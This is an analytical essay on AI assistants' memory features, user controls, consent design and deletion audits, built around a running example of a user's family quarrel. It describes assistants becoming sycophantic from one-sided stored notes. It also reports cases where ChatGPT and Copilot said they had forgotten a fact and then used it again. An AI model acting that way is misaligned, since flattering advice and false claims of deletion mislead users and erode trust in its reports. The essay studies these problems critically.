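In both surveys that asked about past behavior, deleting chats was much more common than opting out of training. A delete option is usually next to the chat, while the training switch is in a settings menu, so convenience may explain part of the difference. The motives also differ, since some of the people surveyed by Kwesi and colleagues worried about a spouse or relative reading their chats, which deleting a conversation helps prevent. That worry gives people no reason to manage memory for better advice, because someone reading over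 their shoulder couldn't tell that a stored note had made an answer too agreeable.

There is little direct evidence on memory settings. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women seeking sexual and reproductive health information, only three participants had actively used their chatbot's privacy and security settings, in ways such as turning memory off, using temporary chats and opting out of training. The women in the study had stronger reasons than most users to limit what a chatbot keeps, since some asked about matters as sensitive as abortion.

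### Checking again next month

If the woman manages to delete the note about her sister but leaves memory on, the system can write a new one when she complains about her sister again in July. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that most memory tools only help people act on what a system has already kept. Users have to notice what it should not have kept and fix it one memory at a time.

The users in Garimella's analysis had about 16 memories each on average, and those studied by Dash and colleagues who had any averaged about 32. Most people could read a list of either length in a few minutes. Remembering to do so for as long as they use the assistant is harder when nothing prompts them. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

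Checking a synthesized memory is less reliable because the summary users see can be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial AI agents, argues that viewing and deleting memories gives users limited control when memory is on by default and the system stores more than they can see.

Users may also check whether notes are accurate but miss that they are one-sided. Dash and colleagues compared ChatGPT's notes with what the user had written and found that most were faithful. In one of the exceptions, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana". A user reading through the list would probably catch errors of this kind. But if a user wrote that her sister refuses to help with their mother, a note saying so would count as faithful even if the sister drives their mother to every appointment. In the sycophancy experiments, notes did the most damage when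 they kept the user's side and left out the reply. She is unlikely to delete such a note, because it matches what she believes.

### Why controls go unused

Researchers call it the "privacy paradox" when people say they worry about their data but do little to protect it. They disagree about why this happens, and the reason matters for memory. Setting neglect means leaving available controls unused even though the current setting conflicts with one's stated preference, so people who are happy with memory and leave it on don't count.

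Indifference explains some of the low use of these controls. Only 7% of the UK users surveyed had opted out of training, and 74% were at most slightly concerned about it. Only 9% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. These may not be the same people as the 7% who opted out, but overall, low use matches low concern. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants understood training only as a vague kind of product improvement. If so, some of the indifference comes from not knowing what training involves.

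Leaving a setting alone can also be a sensible way to save effort. According to the privacy calculus theory, people weigh the convenience of sharing information against the risk and often decide that sharing is worth it. Some of the students Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked not having to explain the same assignment again, and kept bank details and unpublished research out of their chats. Withholding those details protected them with less effort than managing memory. This works well for a bank card number but badly for a family quarrel, because a person who wants advice about the quarrel has to describe it.

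Some people have a preference but leave the controls alone out of resignation, because they expect them to fail. Kwesi and colleagues found that 59 of their 354 participants (17%) believed no control could really protect them. One said that he could delete his Facebook account but couldn't make the company delete its copy. Malki and colleagues warn that such inaction is easy to mistake for apathy.

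Some researchers doubt that there is much of a privacy paradox. Kwesi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues that found no significant difference between people's privacy intentions and their behavior. They conclude that stated preferences probably predict behavior better when the question is about a specific situation. For example, someone who says she cares about privacy might want an assistant to remember her diet but not what she says about her sister.

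Each of these explanations probably applies to some users, but the surveys don't allow a good estimate of how many. An experiment could separate them better by showing people the notes saved about them and explaining what memory does. Users who had been unaware might then change their settings, while indifferent users would not. Resigned users might act only if they could see that deletion worked, and users avoiding effort might act if it took a single tap.

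For sycophancy and dependence, ignorance probably explains much more than it does for privacy. Most people have heard of data leaks and can roughly weigh them against convenience. Few are likely to know that a stored note can make an assistant more likely to side with them. Neither the UK survey nor the survey by Gumusel and colleagues included a question about this.

### The missing figure

No developer appears to have published how many of its users turn memory off, delete a memory or open the page that lists their memories. The donated histories don't show this either. Of the 1,057 people in the data used by Zaman and Hoque, 766 (72%) had at least one saved memory. Some of the other 28% may have turned memory off, as the researchers note, but some may never have said anything that ChatGPT would save. People who turned memory off after it had saved something would still have those entries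 in their histories, so the share who turned it off could be higher or lower than 28%.

Of the 80 participants in the sample collected by Dash and colleagues, 48 lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. At least 33 of these 48 must have had saved memories, even if every participant from elsewhere had them too. If saved memories were off by default in the European Union when ChatGPT wrote these entries, as BGR's 2025 report suggests, then more than two-thirds of these regular users had turned memory on themselves. That would be good evidence that many people want it. But the default may have been different at the time, or the report may have been wrong. OpenAI could check this in its own records.

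How much a memory switch could reduce sycophancy overall depends heavily on the share of users who turn memory off, which is the missing number. Suppose that turning it off halves a user's exposure to sycophancy, roughly the effect of removing the memory profile for Claude Sonnet 4, and that sycophancy is spread evenly across users. If 7% turned memory off, the share that opted out of training in the UK survey, total sycophancy would fall by 3.5%. If 31% did, the share that had deleted their chat history, it would fall by nearly 16%. The switch would be almost irrelevant to the overall problem in the first case and a useful partial remedy in the second.

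Even if a developer published what share of users switch memory off, readers would learn little about what users want unless the developer also reported how many of those who kept memory on had looked at the notes saved about them.

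## Do more prompts and consent requests give users better control?

If few users open the memory settings, an assistant could ask them each time before it saves something. Websites have tried this on a huge scale with cookie notices, which ask visitors whether a site may store small files that help advertisers recognize them. Experiments show that people's answers depend heavily on how the notice is designed. Prompts about memory can still give users more control, but probably only if they are rare and appear when the user can judge the consequences.

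### The cost of asking every time

Consent fatigue is the decline in people's attention to permission requests as the requests multiply. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) measured how long visitors to a German shopping website took to answer a cookie notice. The median was 4 to 5 seconds for simple notices and 7 to 8 seconds for notices with a checkbox for each purpose or company.

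At that speed, asking about every item on ChatGPT's older list of saved memories would take little time. The users in Dash and colleagues' sample who had saved memories averaged about 32 each, so they could answer every request in under three minutes. But newer systems write notes continually. If, for example, a user has ten chats a day and the system asks to save two notes from each, the user would get 7,300 requests a year. Answering them would take about ten hours at 5 seconds each, or about 30 hours if the user spent 15 seconds reading and considering each note. The number of notes is a guess, since no maker appears to publish how many its system writes.

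Boredom is probably a bigger problem than time. In Garimella's analysis, 84 of 12,112 saved memories were highly sensitive, or about one in 144. A user who got 20 requests a day would see a highly sensitive one about once a week, among notes on recipes and deadlines, and by then she would probably be approving everything without reading it. Even a careful reader might miss the note about the sister, because a family quarrel isn't obviously sensitive.

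### What changes people's answers to cookie notices

Utz and colleagues showed different versions of a notice to 82,890 visitors. Its position strongly affected whether people responded: 2.9% responded to a thin bar at the top of the screen, compared with 37.1% for a box at the bottom left, which was more likely to cover what they were trying to read. Adding a link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

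Ticking the boxes in advance had a much larger effect. Visitors saw a checkbox for each purpose, such as marketing or analytics. The optional boxes were all empty in one version and all ticked in another. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes were empty and 83.55% when they were ticked. The website assigned the versions in rotation, so the two groups presumably had similar preferences. Most of them just submitted the boxes as they were already set. Records from about 2,000 other websites showed the same pattern, with acceptance rates of 5.6% when the boxes were empty and 98.8% when they were ticked.

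In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on the notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Few visitors took the survey, so their reasons may not be typical. Visitors declined at about the same rate when refusing took five or six extra clicks as when it took one button. Apparently, people with a firm preference can get past a bad design, but others end up with whatever the designer chose.

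Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested how the layout of consent pop-ups affects people's choices. They had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added pop-ups to the websites they normally visited, and each person answered 32 of them. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Blocking the website with the pop-up made no difference to acceptance, though people ignored the non-blocking version much more often. In 93.1% of cases, people never went past the pop-up's first page.

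Acceptance fell by 8 to 20 percentage points when the first page of the pop-up listed the purposes of the tracking, the companies involved, or both. But users agreed to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. The detail seems to have made people warier without leading them to pick and choose. Similarly, a user who disliked one note in a memory prompt that listed several might refuse them all.

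The sample was small, with 40 people, most of them young and university-educated. Nouwens and colleagues consider this a best case, because such people should understand consent screens better than most. Even so, when shown their own answers, 11 participants said these did not match what they wanted. The design of the pop-ups was the most common explanation for mismatches, and some participants complained of fatigue because the pop-ups appeared so often.

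The same team examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites in 2019. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 11.8% met the researchers' minimum standard under European law, so requiring companies to ask for consent had not ensured that they did so fairly.

### Mild and aggressive pressure

Cookies do website visitors no visible harm, so many may not care how they answer consent requests. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested a choice that people thought would cost them money. After American adults answered questions about privacy, the researchers falsely claimed to have signed them up for a data protection plan that would charge a monthly fee after a free trial.

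The control group saw a plain offer. In the mild version, participants had to choose between a preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" then had to state that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added as many as three screens with countdown timers, then a confirmation screen where choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

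Strahilevitz (2022), in a presentation also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, reported that 11% of people accepted the plain offer, 26% the mild version and 42% the aggressive one. The aggressive version made people angry, and 11% of them quit the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without causing meaningful backlash.

A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested individual tricks. Half of the participants had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes, but only half of those knew they had accepted. Raising the monthly price from $8.99 to $38.99 did not significantly change how many people accepted. Participants who saw the price only in small gray print were in a better mood than those who saw the plain offer.

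A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that a company's users understood what they agreed to. But the comparison with memory is imperfect, because most people who bought the plan under pressure probably had little use for it, whereas many people do want an assistant that remembers them. The same design could steer those people into something they would have chosen anyway.

### Do memory settings steer users?

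*Cookiescanner* (2023) summarizes a scheme by Gray and colleagues that sorts dark patterns by strategy, such as nagging people or making a process more difficult. The scheme could help check memory settings for preselected answers, options that take unequal effort, bundled settings, loss framing (wording that stresses what people lose by refusing) and repeated requests.

Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry principle for telling dark patterns from settings that are merely clumsy. Under it, a company that asks people who decline "Are you sure?" must also ask people who accept. A design steers users if it makes one choice harder than the other, but is only inconvenient if it burdens both equally. He makes an exception for options that few people would want. The principle is useful for judging memory settings because outsiders can compare the effort of two choices but can't see what a designer intended.

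| Feature | Documented example | Steering or inconvenience? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer selected in advance | Memory is on by default in Gemini and in Claude's individual plans | Steering towards memory |
| Answer selected in advance | Claude's storage of sensitive topics is off by default | Steering away from memory |
| Unequal effort | ChatGPT can save a remark unasked, but users may have to delete the chat and the note separately | Steering towards keeping the remark |
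| Unequal effort | Claude's memory switch for a single chat locks after the first message | Inconvenience, since it locks both choices |
| Bundled settings | Gemini's Memory summary requires the setting that lets Google train on chats | Steering towards training |
| Loss framing | No clear example in the memory settings | Not established |
| Repeated requests | Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive item | Neither, since it reminds users of what they have allowed |

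Gemini's bundling of memory with training is the clearest problem. It doesn't seem technically necessary, since ChatGPT has a separate switch for each. Gemini's Memory does need saved chats, but saving a chat doesn't require training on it.

ChatGPT's separate deletion of chats and memories is harder to judge. Some users want to delete an old chat but keep the useful facts from it, and a single delete button would remove both. A checkbox for also deleting the related memories would let users choose. The steering probably comes from an awkward design rather than an attempt to trap users.

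Preselecting the memory option clearly steers people, but whether it is a dark pattern depends on how many of them would have refused memory if asked a neutral question, which is still unknown. Loss framing, which emphasizes what users would lose by turning memory off, can be either informative or manipulative. The older Copilot app erased what it had stored when a user turned memory off, and a warning about that would be useful. Labeling the button for turning memory off "I don't want helpful answers" would be manipulative.

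### Anthropic's request to train on chats

In August 2025 Anthropic asked people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train its models on their chats. This choice was separate from memory controls, so refusing would not make Claude's answers less flattering. But the request shows how a prompt's design can undermine a real choice.

Anthropic had trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, but switched to doing so unless they turned it off, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a toggle labeled "You can help improve Claude", as MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a prominent black "Accept" button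 and a small toggle that was already on and easy to miss.

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic said users could choose whether to let it use their chats, which it said would help it detect harmful content more accurately and improve future models. New users could choose when they signed up. Existing users had until October 8 (MacRumors initially reported September 28), after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Users could refuse and keep their access. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep new and resumed chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

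The critics are right about the pop-up's layout. It combined a preselected answer with a prominent button, and Utz and colleagues found that both raise acceptance. It also put the training choice in the same window as the new terms, so a user who only wanted to get back to work could agree to both with one click. But refusing was easier than in many cookie notices, because the toggle was on the first screen and refusing took only one extra click.

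Anthropic also deserves some credit for asking. King, Klyman and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that all six American developers they studied appeared to train on chats by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* calls Anthropic's move a "quiet change", which seems unfair because the company emailed users and showed them a pop-up. Criticizing only badly designed requests could reward companies that never ask.

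Anthropic correctly tells users that they can change their minds at any time, but someone who accidentally agrees to training on their chats can't fully undo it. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off stops future training on a user's chats but does not remove them from models that Anthropic has already trained or started training. Someone who refuses at first can agree later and lose nothing. A neutral request would have had two equal buttons with neither selected, in a separate window from the new terms.

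### When a prompt helps

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* provides some evidence that a well-timed prompt can help. Ten computer science students used a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as summarizing emails and searching a housing contract. In the first session, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody used the built-in controls. In the second session, a panel appeared when they tried to send a message containing details such as a name, a home address or a Social Security number. The panel let them remove or disguise each item, or open the settings for training and memory.

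Nine students tried to send such details, and eight used the panel to hide some or all of what it had flagged. They often considered whether the task required the information. One kept names because a summary of emails would be less useful without them, while another removed dates of birth because they were irrelevant to a car lease. Visitors rarely reason this way about cookie notices, probably because they can't see which data a site will collect or connect it to anything they are trying to do.

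The panel was less helpful for memory. Eight students noticed or explored the built-in controls and five used at least one, but only two turned memory off, and both were unsure what this would do. Students had a good reason to leave memory on, which may partly explain this result. The simulation's "memory" was only the last seven messages, so turning it off, unlike in ChatGPT, made the chatbot forget the current conversation.

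Wording also influenced one student, who wanted to opt out of training but decided not to after reading the description in the settings. The researchers had modeled that description on ChatGPT's, which stresses the benefits of sharing and does not immediately mention privacy risks. Even a well-timed prompt can fail if it leads to a setting with a one-sided explanation.

The students also relied heavily on the panel. Four noticed or suspected that it had missed sensitive details, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them. Only one student tried to find and remove such details. Claude's notices about sensitive topics could have a similar side effect if users assume that notes without a notice, probably including the one about the sister, are harmless.

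We can't tell from this study whether the benefits would last. Students always got the panel in the second session, when they already knew the kind of task. They used it for about an hour, with information the researchers had supplied. After a few months of real use, students might dismiss the panel as quickly as they would a cookie notice.

*Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* examines how people judge their choices when a chatbot connects to other services. The researchers ran two surveys with 486 participants, using short descriptions of imagined situations, and then interviewed 16 people. For personalization, participants sometimes trusted chatbots more when they were connected to outside companies' services. But when a chatbot shared data externally, participants felt more in control if it was part of a single company's family of products.

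Trust and a sense of control can therefore diverge, and neither measures how much control a person has. A company that tested its consent screen by asking users whether they felt in control could choose the most reassuring screen over the most informative one. The surveys used imaginary situations, so they don't show what participants would do when a real prompt interrupted their work.

### Asking less often and at a better time

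A prompt is more likely to inform users if it concerns a specific piece of information, appears while that information is relevant, and makes both answers equally easy. Claude's notice that it has just saved a sensitive item meets the first two conditions, since the user can still remember what she wrote. A general request to "turn on memory for better answers" mainly gets users to agree without informing them, because they can't know which remarks they will regret sharing and the highlighted accept button steers them toward yes.

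Asking before the assistant uses a note might work better than asking before it saves one. In June, the assistant could show the woman its note that she is estranged from her sister and offer to answer the wedding question without it. Two such prompts a week, at 15 seconds each, would take her about 26 minutes a year, compared with 30 hours for considering every new note in the earlier illustration.

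Even then, she would probably let the assistant use the note, because it matches her view of the quarrel. To help with sycophancy, the prompt would have to tell her something she hadn't considered, such as that the note records only her side. The assistant could also show her its answers with and without the note. She might still prefer the more flattering one, but she would at least see that the note had changed the advice. The experiments on cookies and privacy panels did not test anything like this.

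To check whether its prompt informs people, a company can randomly vary which answer comes first or which button it highlights. If the acceptance rate changes a great deal, it reflects the design more than the users' wishes. A stable rate would be a better sign, but the company should also ask people a minute later what they chose and what it does. The double-negative question in the data protection experiment would have failed the second check, because half of those who accepted the plan did not know they had.

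## When someone uses a memory control, what does it stop?

Suppose the woman who fell out with her sister spends an evening finding every setting and reading the help pages. She can remove much of what the assistant has stored about the quarrel, though she often can't confirm that all of it is gone. She has much less control over whether the assistant takes her side.

### What each ChatGPT control leaves behind

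The table below follows OpenAI's help page on memory and a second page, OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

| What she does | What stops | What remains | What she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches memory off | Personalization from memory | Her past chats; limited safety notes | That the switch is off |
| Deletes a saved memory | Use of that item in later chats | The chat it came from, and mentions elsewhere | That the item has left the list |
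| Deletes the March chat | Use of that chat as a source | Any saved memory made from it | That the chat has left her history |
| Tells ChatGPT to forget the quarrel | Use of the saved memory, if the system picks the right one | The original chat | Whether the item has left the list |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Some or most references to the quarrel | The source | Whether the quarrel comes up, but not whether it affects answers |
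| Opens a personalized temporary chat | New memories | Use of existing memories and custom instructions | Her choice at the start |
| Opens an unpersonalized temporary chat | New memories, and use of existing ones | Limited safety notes | Her choice at the start |

Switching memory off stops the most, but only while it stays off. The user's old chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she switches memory on again. If she turned it off in June to see whether the advice changed, then turned it back on in July, ChatGPT could again draw on a quarrel from her old chats. She also has to choose the right option. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reported in June 2026 that disabling the new memory system brought back the older list of saved memories rather than turning memory off entirely.

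Memory switches don't turn off ChatGPT's safety notes, which are a separate system. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these notes as short summaries of earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or danger to others. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. This separation is probably good for users, because someone who turns memory off in the hope of less flattering advice keeps this protection. But the summaries cover acute danger, so they won't help a person who is slowly getting into the habit of asking the app before asking anyone else.

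Removing one subject takes more work than it appears from the menu. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove the information from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps. The woman would have to delete the note, the March chat about her landlord and the June chat in which the assistant brought up her sister. If she had connected Gmail, she would also have to deal with any emails between her and her sister. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

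"Don't mention this again" is useful for someone who doesn't want to be reminded of an ex-partner or a death. OpenAI says that this control reduces references to the information and leaves the source in place. It doesn't say whether the information can still influence an answer that doesn't mention it. Ramesh (2026) draws the same distinction between an assistant that stops repeating a fact and one that no longer has it, in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* The control could even make the problem of sycophancy worse, because if the assistant still favours the woman's side but never mentions her sister, she loses the one sign that memory was involved.

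She also has no complete list to check, because both the memory summary and the sources under an answer can leave things out. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a user can quickly spot a wrong fact she stated herself, but a wrong assumption the system made about her is much harder to see.

The effect of a control can also change. In June, Thurrott described temporary chats as neither using existing memories nor creating new ones. They can now use existing memories unless the user opts out at the start. Someone who learned about the feature in June could easily believe she was getting a fresh opinion when the assistant could still use its memories of her.

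### Claude's topic files

Anthropic says users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, which is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its summary. Editing or deleting a topic affects every later conversation. If a user tells Claude in a chat to forget something, the change takes effect from the next conversation.

Pausing memory in Claude also works more cleanly than turning it off in ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude keeps its existing notes during a pause but doesn't use them, and it won't add anything from conversations held during the pause, even after the user turns memory back on. Resetting memory permanently deletes all of it, including the separate memory for each project.

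Deleting a conversation does not delete the notes that Claude made from it. Claude's older system removed deleted conversations from its running synthesis within 24 hours. The August 2026 redesign made notes easier to inspect and edit but made deleting a chat less effective, and users who relied on the old behavior may not have noticed.

If the woman has a paid plan and deletes the topic about her sister but keeps the March chat, Claude's chat search can still find the quarrel there. She could notice this, because the search appears as a step in the conversation and Claude links to the chats it cites.

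TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that users also cannot keep memory on in chat while preventing Cowork from using it. This matters for sycophancy because, if a user asks for gentle feedback during a painful conversation about her family, a note of that preference could carry over to a Cowork task that reviews her business plan.

### Forty-eight hours after deletion

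*FORGETMENOT* tested whether memory controls in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika work as the help pages describe. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as an illness or a job promotion, and revealed the details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember them. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory, and asked about each detail directly. Later they deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

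| Assistant | Answers revealing the detail, with chats deleted | With chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika still revealed the detail in 13.4% of answers after both deletions. The researchers had chosen unusual details to make guessing hard, but some correct answers could still be lucky guesses, for example about how many children someone has. Guessing is a poor explanation for ChatGPT still disclosing ulcerative colitis or estrangement from a parent.

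It is less clear why deletion failed. In a second round with differently worded conversations, Copilot revealed only 1.9% after deletion, compared with 23.8% in the first. A difference that large suggests that deletion sometimes fails or takes a long time, rather than that Copilot always keeps a fixed amount. Gemini's result also suggests a delay. The researchers couldn't find its option for deleting memory and deleted the chats in both conditions, so the 48-hour wait may explain much of the improvement. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time, and a test after 30 days might have found less.

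ChatGPT's visible list of memories was also incomplete. After the researchers deleted the chats, the list showed about 40% of the 83 details, while direct questions brought out about 71%. Claude's list showed 25%, the same share that direct questions brought out. That match supports Anthropic's claim that users can see what Claude remembers, although the audit took place in June and July 2026, before Anthropic redesigned the feature. The audit also covered only free accounts and two invented people, so the exact percentages could easily differ for other users. The failures are still serious, because the researchers followed the official instructions more carefully than most users would.

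### How a deleted fact comes back

Even when deletion removes exactly what the user selected, the assistant may be able to infer the deleted information from what remains. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example from Gemini. A user said he lived in Paris, asked whether there was a nearby river he could swim in, and then asked about museums. He deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining messages still included a statement that swimming in the Seine was prohibited and a recommendation to visit the Louvre. When he later asked for a job application paragraph that named his preferred city, Gemini wrote that it was Paris.

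The same thing could happen with the quarrel if the woman deleted her message about her sister but kept the reply, which suggested how to write to a relative after a long silence.

Ohrimenko also found that asking an assistant to forget can fail completely. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it used the fact again in its next message. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user removed an item from saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain the information, but it later referred to the item because the chat was still there. These are single examples from August 2026, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

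To test whether an agent forgets facts on request, Ohrimenko built a simple one and ran it on two small OpenAI models. In one test, the agent learned ten facts about each of 100 invented people, and the user then asked it to forget one fact per person. Before the requests, both models answered every question about those facts correctly. Afterwards, one still answered 96% correctly and the other 98.5%. In another test, with biographies of invented authors, one model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the requests, probably because each request repeated the fact the user wanted to remove.

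We can infer little from these rates about the delete buttons in commercial products, because the agent kept the whole conversation in its context and had only a written instruction to remove things on request. A model can't remove something from its context just by agreeing to. The rates are still good evidence that a reply of "I've forgotten that" doesn't show that anything was deleted, and that the settings page is a better place to check.

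Ohrimenko's proposed solution, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model read before writing each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply the model wrote after reading it, then every reply written after reading those, and so on. With DeLLM, the models answered only 2.5% of questions about the deleted facts correctly, close to the 1% to 1.7% for models that had never seen them. They still answered all the questions about the other facts.

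If the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, deleting an early message would also delete every later reply. DeLLM therefore gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages. In a separate test of long conversations, this limit lowered accuracy from 84% to 79% for one model and from 76% to 69% for the other. A simpler method deletes every message worded like the unwanted one. To remove as much as DeLLM, it had to delete so many unrelated messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to about 26%.

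DeLLM doesn't trace links between the user's own messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written "I run beside the Seine", the second message stays. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 456 invented secrets, each hidden in one to three months of fictional conversation. In one, the user asks the assistant to forget that her company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. Other messages mention the contract, the firm's owner, a dinner with the owner's husband, and his job, which together reveal the secret.

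After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret outright, models given the remaining clues could still work it out in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and on which of five memory designs stored the conversations. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, the rate fell to between 39% and 76%. But when the models had to rely on the memory system's own search, they answered correctly in only 4% to 33% of cases. A user who tests a deletion by asking about the secret could therefore get a reassuring "I don't know" while most of the clues remain.

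For advice, the lower figures are more relevant, since a clue the system doesn't retrieve can't influence the answer. But a question about the wedding might retrieve different clues from a question about the quarrel. The researchers also planted about eight clues for each secret, which may be more than most real secrets leave, though a family quarrel that someone has discussed for months probably leaves at least that many.

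Stored images can also reveal deleted facts. *MemLeak* (2026) tested memory that includes images and found that tracing and deleting linked entries reduced the leakage of deleted facts from 48.7% to 12.0%. Having a model look for related images reduced it to 2.0%, but the model marked 21% of the remaining images for removal. A user might accept that to forget a relationship, but probably not to remove an old address.

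### Deleting the quarrel, keeping the preference

These gaps are the main problem for privacy, because the user doesn't want the company to have the information. A user worried about sycophancy, though, may be happy for the assistant to know about her sister as long as it gives her honest advice. Memory controls sort information by item, topic or source, and none of them directly limits how much a note can influence the assistant's judgment.

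Suppose one evening in April, after a blunt answer, the woman says she needs some support. The system saves the note "Prefers supportive, encouraging answers." In June she reviews her saved memories. She deletes the note about the quarrel because it is private and painful, but keeps the one about supportive answers, which looks about as harmless as a preference for short paragraphs.

She then asks whether she should go to the wedding. The assistant no longer has a record of the quarrel, so she explains that her sister refuses to help with their mother and that she can't face seeing her. The system adds the remaining note to the model's context, which now contains a new one-sided account and what looks like a standing request for encouragement. The model may well tell her that she doesn't owe it to anyone to go. Her deletion removed a fact she had to supply again but left the note that affects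 how the assistant responds to it.

The remaining note, that she prefers encouragement, also applies more widely than the one about the quarrel. The quarrel matters for questions about her family, while a preference for encouragement could soften an assessment of her business plan, her cover letter or her decision to stop taking a medicine. That preference isn't on Anthropic's list of sensitive topics either, and both companies treat such notes as normal memory. OpenAI includes instructions about how ChatGPT should respond among the preferences that memory should follow, and Anthropic lists communication preferences among the things Claude remembers.

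No experiment described so far has compared deleting these two notes. Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that the note about support would make the assistant validate her more, but that it may change the tone of the advice more than the verdict. For example, the assistant could be supportive and still say that her sister may be exhausted.

She could also edit the note instead of deleting it. Changing it to "Prefers a kind tone, and wants to hear the other person's side" would keep what she probably wanted in April and add a useful request. Users can make corrections like this in both Claude's topic files and ChatGPT's memory summary. In the sycophancy experiments, retracting a mistaken belief worked far better than a general warning about memories, so specific wording may help. But she would first have to recognize that a pleasant and accurate note could be a problem.

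*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests what an assistant does with a memory after retrieving it. Depending on the question, the assistant should ignore the memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. The woman's preference for support justifies phrasing bad news gently, but not leaving it out. A delete button removes the note for both purposes.

### What remains with memory off

Switching memory off would keep both of her notes out of the assistant's answers, along with any others she had overlooked. It can't remove sycophancy that memory didn't cause, which was most of the sycophancy in some of the models that Jain and colleagues tested.

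Turning memory off also doesn't clear the current chat, so an hour spent describing her sister's failings can still influence the answer about the wedding. Starting a new chat would remove those complaints, but if memory is on, some of them may come back as notes, so doing both works better than doing either alone.

The controls are even less suited to limiting dependence, since most of it probably comes from things other than memory. A temporary chat could even hide the habit. If someone opens one every night to ask whether her partner is angry with her, and doesn't save the chats, she can't scroll back and see that she has asked the same question nine times, and the assistant can't point it out. Memory might help if the assistant used it to say that she had asked before and to ask whether she had spoken to her partner.

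### Getting a second opinion

An unpersonalized temporary chat works well for checking advice. ChatGPT leaves out all the woman's memories and custom instructions, so she doesn't have to find the misleading note, judge whether it is fair or trust that a deletion has worked. Claude's incognito chats also don't use existing memories, according to TechRepublic. She can use either and still keep memory for recipes and travel plans.

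She could ask about the wedding in a normal chat, then ask the same question, with the same details, in an unpersonalized one. If the assistant tells her to stay away in the normal chat but in the other asks what she would lose by going, memory may have influenced the first answer. Answers vary between attempts, so she should try each version two or three times before drawing a conclusion.

She could also address her own framing by describing a disagreement between two sisters without saying which one she is. The model's answer then can't favor her just because she is the user, although her choice of details could still tilt it her way. If she gets agreement in both the normal and unpersonalized chats, this probably helps more than any memory setting.

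The second opinion may be more independent but less informed. Her normal chat may have drawn on the fact that her mother was too ill to attend, but the temporary chat won't have that fact unless she mentions it. The temporary chat also drops any custom instruction asking for blunt criticism, which could make it more flattering than her usual chats. She can fix both problems by adding the missing facts and the instruction to her question. If she wants to keep the answer, she can copy it elsewhere, because saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one that ChatGPT can use for memory.

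## Would the people most at risk choose protection?

A second opinion helps only someone who suspects that she needs one. The woman who fell out with her sister may not suspect anything, because an assistant that takes her side seems to understand the situation. If memory does most of its harm to people like her, a large number of other users could switch it off without preventing much. The argument goes like this:

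1. The harm is often pleasant while it is happening.
2. People who find it pleasant often don't see it as harm.
3. People who don't see something as harm are less likely to use a control against it.
4. So the people who use memory controls bear less than their share of the harm.

There is good evidence that people like sycophantic answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether they recognize the harm. There is very little evidence on whether this stops them from using controls.

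### Do people like sycophantic answers?

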